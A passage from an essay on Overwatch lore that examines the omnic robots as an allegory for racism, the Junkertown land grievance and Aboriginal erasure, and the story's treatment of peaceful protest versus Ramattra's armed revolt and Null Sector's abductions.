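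A defender of the distrustful humans could argue, without blaming omnics, that even a kind and peaceful omnic neighbour could be turned into a weapon against its will, because its mind can be overridden. God programs can take control of independent omnics, and human hackers can interfere with them too. For the hacking, the wiki cites *The Hero of Numbani*, a novel set in a city where humans and omnics live as equals. In another case, from *Searching*, Lynx hacks Sombra in Numbani, and Sombra hacks back and plants a program that later makes Lynx collapse.

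This reply is the best one available to the distrustful side. It justifies protecting omnics against intrusion, and perhaps taking extra care with those who run a power station or carry weapons, but it doesn't justify treating omnics as inferior. An omnic is the first victim of any takeover, because it loses control of its own body, so most omnics would presumably want such protection as much as their neighbours do.

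Racists have often claimed that the people they hate carry a hidden danger, which an individual's good behaviour cannot disprove. That claim is false of human beings but partly true of omnics, which damages the allegory. Anyone who uses omnics to think about racism has to leave out this part of the comparison.

### Junkertown's quarrel over land

The people of Junkertown have a grievance over land, unrelated to the God programs. The Australian government granted omnics land where people already lived. Roadhog's official biography, quoted in *Appropriation or Erasure?* (Wallis, 2023), describes these residents as "survivalists, solar farmers, and people who just wanted to be left alone". They formed the Australian Liberation Front, and those who survived its revolt and the omnium's explosion became the Junkers.

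The Junkers lost their homes for the omnics' benefit, and resenting that isn't racism. But their quarrel is mainly with the government and partly with whichever omnics accepted the land. A robot in the Scrapyard may have had no say in either decision. Ethnic hatred in the real world also often grows out of genuine disputes over land, so having a grievance doesn't clear the Junkers of prejudice.

A Junker's treatment of omnics who had nothing to do with the Outback can help separate grievance from prejudice. Junkrat insults omnic heroes from other continents and is hostile in Numbani, an African city unconnected to his losses. His hatred now covers all omnics, whatever started it.

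Wallis, a Dharug scholar, argued that the land was not the government's to give. Aboriginal Australians maintain that they never ceded sovereignty over it, and in 2006 they made up about a quarter of the Outback's population. Yet the biography's list of displaced people doesn't mention them, and none of the named characters associated with Australia is identifiably Aboriginal. Early concept art gave Junkrat darker skin and white body paint, but the artists dropped both. Wallis found only one trace of Aboriginal culture, a didgeridoo in a piece of background music.

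In Wallis's reading, the Junkers take the place of the people whom settlers dispossessed. Players who choose Junkrat or Roadhog can see themselves as victims of colonisation without feeling uneasy about whose country they are on. Resistance also does more harm to the land than the government's seizure of it, which echoes an old excuse for oppressing Aboriginal people. Wallis did not accuse the developers of racist intent, but the criticism gives a concrete example of Bazile's general complaint. Blizzard wrote a story about dispossession in Australia using settlers and robots, and left out Aboriginal people.

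### Sworn enemies on one team

Almost none of this affects matches. *The Pro Strats of Healsluts* (Bohunicky and Youngblood, 2019), an article mainly about sexual role-play among players, applies the term "ludonarrative dissonance" to *Overwatch*. The game designer Clint Hocking coined the term for a conflict between a game's story and what players do in it. The article's example is Reaper and Soldier: 76, sworn enemies who can fight on the same team although the story makes this impossible.

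In matches, omnics and the people who hate them are on equal terms and can play on the same team. Zarya can shield Zenyatta while he heals her. According to the wiki's advice for Torbjörn players, Orisa is "one of your best friends" on defense because her barriers protect his turret. In the story, omnics are dangerous because they can be hacked, but in matches Sombra can also hack Zarya, who is human.

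These mixed teams make players work with people they dislike against a common enemy, an idea Blizzard used to advertise *Searching*, and someone sympathetic to the company might see a lesson in that. But the teams are arbitrary, and the omnic who heals Zarya in one match may be her target in the next. Her prejudice also has no effect on play. Her shield protects an omnic just as well after she has insulted him, so a player has little reason to hear the insult as more than banter.

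That matters because, as Kotaku's *Torbjörn and Brigitte’s father/daughter relationship* observed, the game showed the heroes' relationships almost entirely through their banter before matches until *Overwatch 2* added story missions. A player who never read the comics would have heard Torbjörn and Zarya insult omnics and never learned that either had changed.

Players care about what the heroes stand for. Välisalo examined the arguments that followed when Blizzard revealed that two human heroes, Tracer and Soldier: 76, were queer. Some players vehemently opposed bringing sexuality into the game, and others were delighted. Evans cited the scholar Christopher Patterson, who holds that playing can make people more aware of injustice but cannot change the system behind it. None of the sources used here measured whether the omnic story changed anyone's attitude to real minorities.

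## Equal rights for omnics: peaceful protest or armed revolt

Omnics disagree about how to end their mistreatment in places like King's Row. They want decent housing, pay for their work, legal standing and protection from attack, but the canon only partly explains how much of this they have. The United Nations forbids anyone to own them. But in the short story *Reflections* (2022), according to Dot Esports' summary, many omnics remain subservient to humans after the war, and some are locked in cells.

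Omnics' legal rights vary by country. Toronto has an omnic attorney, Reggie Buckworth, according to the Overwatch Wiki's *Null Sector*, so Canada presumably lets omnics practise law. In the comic *Uprising* (2017), Gabriel Reyes says that omnics in Britain have "no rights and no citizenship". In the passage that Mic quoted, he adds that Magna Carta, the medieval charter that limited English kings' power, is a thousand years old. He may mean that Britain should treat omnics better after so long, or that its law is out of date.

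Blizzard sets the comic on the eve of a "historic peace accord" in Britain, while Dark Horse's page for *Overwatch #12* sets it on the eve of groundbreaking for "England's new home for omnics". Both may describe the same agreement. It is unclear whether the agreement would have made omnics citizens, and the "new home" could mean good housing or another place to keep them apart from humans.

### Three monks and their methods

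The three omnics with the most developed views on how to win these rights all lived at the Shambali monastery in Nepal. Its leader, Tekhartha Mondatta, preached in public. The monks believe that omnics have souls and are therefore the spiritual equals of humans, and Mondatta hoped that accepting this would help both sides recover from the war. Millions of people embraced the message, and the monks became celebrities. Preaching on that scale can reach voters and governments. Mondatta was in London on the eve of the accord and may have helped bring it about.

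Zenyatta met the Shambali at a protest for omnic equality. He later left because he thought personal contact, not dogma, would reconcile humans and omnics. The older biography, which the Overwatch Archive preserves, places his disagreement straight after the monks' rise to fame, which suggests that the fame itself bothered him. Blizzard's current version places it after his work with Genji, so he seems to have reached this view through his success with one student.

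Zenyatta's method has a good record in the story. Torbjörn and Zarya each soften toward omnics after spending time with a single one, not because of preaching. But neither of them changes a law, and omnics in London would need a great many such friendships to get Parliament's attention.

Ramattra, the third monk, was first an officer on the other side. According to Blizzard's *Ramattra*, he heard rumours of Aurora after the war, made the hard journey to Nepal and studied under Mondatta for years. He also brought Zenyatta to the monastery. He gradually gave up on coexistence as he watched omnics die while the other monks urged patience. The esports.gg article *Overwatch 2 Invasion Story Mission ending foreshadows Genji and Zenyatta cinematic* describes a flashback in which he tells Mondatta, as he leaves, that omnics are "a single-generation race... dying".

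His case for force depends on that fact. A human movement that fails in one generation can succeed in the next, but omnics have no next generation. More of them die each year they spend persuading humans, and a later victory can't replace them. The narrative designer Jurgens-Fyhrie told Plante that each omnic who dies is "an incalculable loss".

This is a good argument against patience, but it doesn't show that fighting would be quicker or save more omnics. If omnics are irreplaceable, that is also a strong reason for them to avoid war. Ramattra's answer, as Jurgens-Fyhrie described it in 2022, is to fight with an army of "dumb machines" and risk no omnic but himself. He would still kill humans, and angry survivors could turn on the omnics who live among them.

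Zenyatta isn't a pacifist either. He fights to protect the innocent, and Jurgens-Fyhrie said that Zenyatta and Ramattra have similar views on the danger of being too passive. They disagree about whether force should defend people or remake the world, and about whether humans are among the people worth defending.

### The murder of Mondatta

In the animated short *Alive* (2016), Mondatta gives a speech for equality in London, where hostility to omnics is strong. Tracer, a former Overwatch agent, learns that someone plans to kill him. She chases the sniper Widowmaker over the rooftops of King's Row, as GameSkinny recounted, but fails to stop her from killing Mondatta. Widowmaker works for Talon, which stokes conflict because it believes conflict makes humanity stronger, so a popular omnic who wanted peace was an obvious target.

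Mondatta's murder happens too late to have turned Ramattra to violence. Ramattra attacks London seven years before the story's present, when Mondatta is still alive and one of his prisoners. At most, the murder confirmed what Ramattra already believed. The 2023 story missions encourage this reading. In their flashback, as Kotaku Australia described it, Mondatta expresses his hope for coexistence as Ramattra leaves, and the film then cuts to Mondatta's assassination.

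Still, Mondatta's murder is weak evidence that persuasion fails. Talon presumably wanted him dead because people were listening to him. His death does show that a peaceful movement needs someone to protect it, and relying on the state for that protection was dangerous in Britain, which gave omnics no rights.

### The London uprising

Ramattra founded Null Sector with three other omnics, Nameless, Lanet and Zera. He protected and united the many omnics who were already fighting back in secret. The group's name refers to the numbers humans had given omnics. Ramattra tells Echo that his followers defy those numbers: "We are zeroes, undefined."

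In London, Ramattra wanted to free the omnics, but also to test how his forces would perform nearly two decades after the war. He got his soldiers by restarting an omnium that Anubis had created in Egypt. When his allies protested, he assured them that these outdated robots, unlike omnics, were expendable.

According to the Overwatch Wiki, Null Sector seizes King's Row and holds it for weeks. By the twenty-seventh day, it has locked the mayor, Mondatta and about a hundred other prisoners in a guarded power plant, and thousands of people need medical aid. The prime minister still forbids Overwatch to intervene. Reyes has secretly sent an agent into the city, and the agent's report reaches Overwatch's commander, Jack Morrison.

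After hearing advice from Ana Amari, Tracer and others, Morrison breaks the ban. He sends Tracer on her first mission, with the knight Reinhardt, the medic Mercy and Torbjörn. Ramattra hasn't planned for this, because he knows Overwatch can't legally operate in Britain. Inverse called Morrison's decision the compassionate choice but "likely the wrong choice", since it seemed to lead towards the organisation's downfall.

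The comic ends as the squad sets out. Players continued the story in a cooperative event that ran from 11 April to 1 May 2017, fighting through Null Sector's robots. On PlayStation Blog, the game's lead writer said the team had been thinking about origin stories and wanted to show Tracer's first mission, the heroes' younger selves and a "flashpoint" in the history of omnics and humans. The stated aims did not include asking whether an oppressed group may use force, and the event left little room for that question because Null Sector was always the enemy.

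The uprising also fails politically. Two days after it ends, Ramattra sees omnic citizens and Mondatta condemn Null Sector as terrorists on the news. Lanet has died in the fighting. In *Reflections*, he rages that if omnics won't support him, he will have to control them, and Nameless and Zera leave him. Blizzard's 2022 announcement, *Ramattra Reveal*, credited him with "incredible support from his people", which is hard to reconcile with the reaction to the London uprising. Perhaps it referred to his underground following.

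### Bazile's objection about non-violence

In a 2019 essay for Phenixx Gaming, Bazile objected to *Uprising* and to the Omnic Crisis for different reasons. Unlike the robots of the Omnic Crisis, London's omnics had a motive, and Bazile thought the city's treatment of them was a valid reason to revolt. But Bazile read the story as teaching that the oppressed must never use violence and that those who do are as bad as their oppressors.

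Bazile argued that real movements don't bear this out. The Stonewall uprising, which did much to launch the modern gay rights movement, was a riot. People now cite Martin Luther King Jr. as proof that non-violence works, although many Americans reviled him at the time and an assassin killed him. Bazile saw Mondatta as a sanitised King, and Null Sector as a caricature of the "violent left" meant to contrast with him. Bazile thought the timing of the attack showed this, because only an unreasonable group would strike on the eve of a peace agreement and set its own cause back by years.

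The objection is partly unfair to the story. *Overwatch* shows that non-violence doesn't keep people safe, since Mondatta is assassinated, as King was, and it has Reyes state the omnics' grievances forcefully. It also doesn't condemn violence in general. Morrison illegally sends armed agents into a foreign city, and the event invites players to enjoy it. But this strengthens the objection in another way, because the heroes may use illegal force for a good cause while the omnics who do so are villains.

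Bazile called the idea that marginalised people should jump straight to war a "crazy hypothetical", but objected that *Overwatch* offers only war and peaceful preaching. Most of the history of protest falls between the two, in strikes, sabotage, riots and self-defence. The canon does mention omnics who were fighting back in secret before Ramattra found them, but *Uprising* tells none of their story.

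### How far Ramattra answers it

Null Sector gained a spokesman when Ramattra became playable in December 2022. Blizzard promoted him in *Building a revolutionary*. In his speeches, he argues that omnics have studied peace and tried to coexist, but humanity isn't interested in sharing the world. He asks how many more omnics should die "to fuel mankind's dreams". Bazile had complained that Null Sector had no sympathetic traits, but its leader now has some.

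Ramattra's abilities express grief more than political argument. He switches between a monk's form, with a staff and a protective barrier, and a huge armoured form that fights with its fists. His strongest ability, Annihilation, surrounds him with a wide ring like that of Zenyatta's Transcendence, but it drains enemies instead of healing allies. Its timer pauses while it is hurting someone. When he uses it, he shouts "Suffer, as I have", a demand for revenge that has little to do with rights.

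Nameless and Zera, in *Reflections*, are a better reply to Bazile. They helped Ramattra free captive omnics without asking humans for permission, but refused to follow him when he wanted to control their own people. They show that an omnic can reject Mondatta's patience without becoming a tyrant. Unfortunately, they then leave the story, and the only organised omnic resistance left is led by Ramattra, the one member of the group who went too far.

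In the comic *Reconciliation* (2025), Zenyatta answers Ramattra directly. Chen's *Ramattra and Zenyatta reunite in new Overwatch 2 comic* describes their meeting under Mondatta's statue in King's Row, some months into a new and much larger Null Sector war. Ramattra calls their teacher naive. Zenyatta replies that Null Sector spreads suffering too, and Ramattra answers that the pain he causes is small compared with human cruelty. Even if he is right, that can't justify hurting people who took no part in the cruelty, and many of his victims are omnics.

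Zenyatta also points out that Ramattra's Talon allies murdered Mondatta. Ramattra admits he fears Talon's greed and betrayal but still wants Zenyatta at his side. Zenyatta refuses to abandon either omnics or humans. Kotaku compared the two to Professor X and Magneto, the leaders in Marvel's *X-Men* comics who disagree over whether mutants can live with humans. The comparison fits their argument, but not Ramattra's treatment of the people he claims to represent.

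### What happens to the liberated

The new war starts with attacks on Paris and Busan and then spreads worldwide. Ramattra broadcasts a message to omnics in the cities under attack: "This is not war, this is liberation." In its preview of the *Invasion* story missions, which were released on 10 August 2023, Game Informer (2023) reported that Null Sector was kidnapping omnics as well as wrecking cities.

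Robots called Subjugators catch omnic civilians and fit a device to their heads. In Toronto, an omnic tries desperately to board a subway train as a Subjugator overpowers him, and Sojourn, a former Overwatch captain, reluctantly says the team can't help. Further on, players pass through rooms full of motionless omnics. They are alive but completely unresponsive, a state Kotaku Australia compared to a synthetic coma. When Torbjörn examines one in his workshop in Gothenburg, its memory banks seem to have been wiped.

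Reinhardt asks whether Torbjörn can't just restore the memories from a backup. The question is callous, and Jurgens-Fyhrie had said a year earlier that omnics can't be restored from backups. If the memories are gone, Ramattra has inflicted on thousands of omnics the incalculable loss he went to war to prevent. This also breaks the promise that he would put no other omnic at risk.

PC Gamer complained that the missions never explain why Null Sector is doing this. *Reconciliation* gives a partial reason. In it, Ramattra tells Zenyatta that he has found a way to preserve and free their people, and that he could have saved more if Overwatch hadn't interfered. On the most charitable reading, he is storing a dying people asleep in Null Sector ships, where no mob can kill them, and may intend to wake them all in a country of their own. The wiki gives such a country as the group's implied goal.

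Even so, Null Sector did not seek the omnics' consent. In its early days, omnics it freed from cells could walk away, but in Toronto, omnics fled to a ferry to escape the group that claimed to be liberating them, and Overwatch had to defend the ferry. Ramattra's broadcast promises a world "of one mind and purpose", and he achieves this by taking away the minds of those who might disagree. Anubis had similarly seized robots by remote control, though those robots had no minds of their own.

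Parts of the invasion don't fit the charitable reading. According to the wiki, Null Sector returns to King's Row to wipe out the underground omnic community it once set out to free. In Numbani, refugees who had thought Null Sector opposed discrimination change their minds when they see its broadcasts.

The abductions follow from Ramattra's rage in *Reflections*, so they are believable as one omnic's decline, but they work less well as a portrayal of armed protest. Once the rebel leader is wiping commuters' memories, players can reject him without deciding whether he was right about Britain, and a milder form of Bazile's objection applies again.

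### The cancelled campaign and Hudson's search

Players never saw how the invasion was supposed to end. Blizzard announced *Overwatch 2* in 2019 with two kinds of cooperative play: Story Missions, which would tell the story of the war with Null Sector in order, and Hero Missions, which would let players develop individual characters. In 2023 the studio dropped the larger plan for Hero Missions. Blizzard's *Director's Take* denied at the time that the cooperative game had been cancelled outright. Three Story Missions followed that August, set in Rio de Janeiro, Toronto and Gothenburg, and cost $15. They sold poorly, and by 2024 the studio had reportedly given up on the rest, according to esports.gg's *Blizzard reportedly abandons Overwatch 2 PvE content*.

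The missions ended with Widowmaker and Sombra closing in on Zenyatta, and players waited two years to learn that the pair were taking him to Ramattra. Kotaku noted that footage from the scrapped campaign showed Zenyatta and Genji fighting Widowmaker and Sombra, and suspected that Blizzard had simplified the plot to suit a comic. An audio drama of almost six minutes, which OpenCritic likened to a PowerPoint presentation, then ended the invasion story. In it, Overwatch pushes back Null Sector, whose ships retreat, and Ramattra disappears.

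This ended the fighting but did not free the subjugated omnics, because the ships took them away. Null Sector was then absent from *The Reign of Talon* in 2026. The largest crime against omnics in the story's present went unresolved for more than three years after the missions came out.

Blizzard returned to Null Sector on 3 December 2026 with the animated short *Shot in the Dark*. In it, the omnic detective Hudson fights Null Sector robots while searching for Rigby, his partner and friend, whom the group abducted in a New York alley. Shepard (2026), in *Damn, It’s Nice To Be Getting Proper Overwatch Cinematics Again*, took the short as a sign that the studio was going back to its cancelled story. Perry (2026), in *Overwatch's New Hero Trailer Teases the 2027 Storyline Players Have Been Waiting*, was sure the short would lead to Ramattra's return and identified a figure in it as almost certainly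 Sojourn.

Blizzard's *Crack the Case in Overwatch Season 6* (2026) describes Hudson following leads all over Midtown to find "the missing omnic population", so the search extends well beyond Rigby. Jude Stacey, a senior narrative designer, told Shepard and other reporters that a detective putting the pieces together was a good way to introduce what comes next. Hudson is a private detective looking for a friend, but if omnics are legal persons, governments also have a duty to search for the missing omnics.

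Rigby's condition will matter to the argument between the monks. If Hudson can wake him with his memories intact, Ramattra at least told Zenyatta the truth about preserving their people, though he still had no right to take them. If Torbjörn's examination was correct and the memories are gone, the Rigby whom Hudson wants to bring home may no longer exist.
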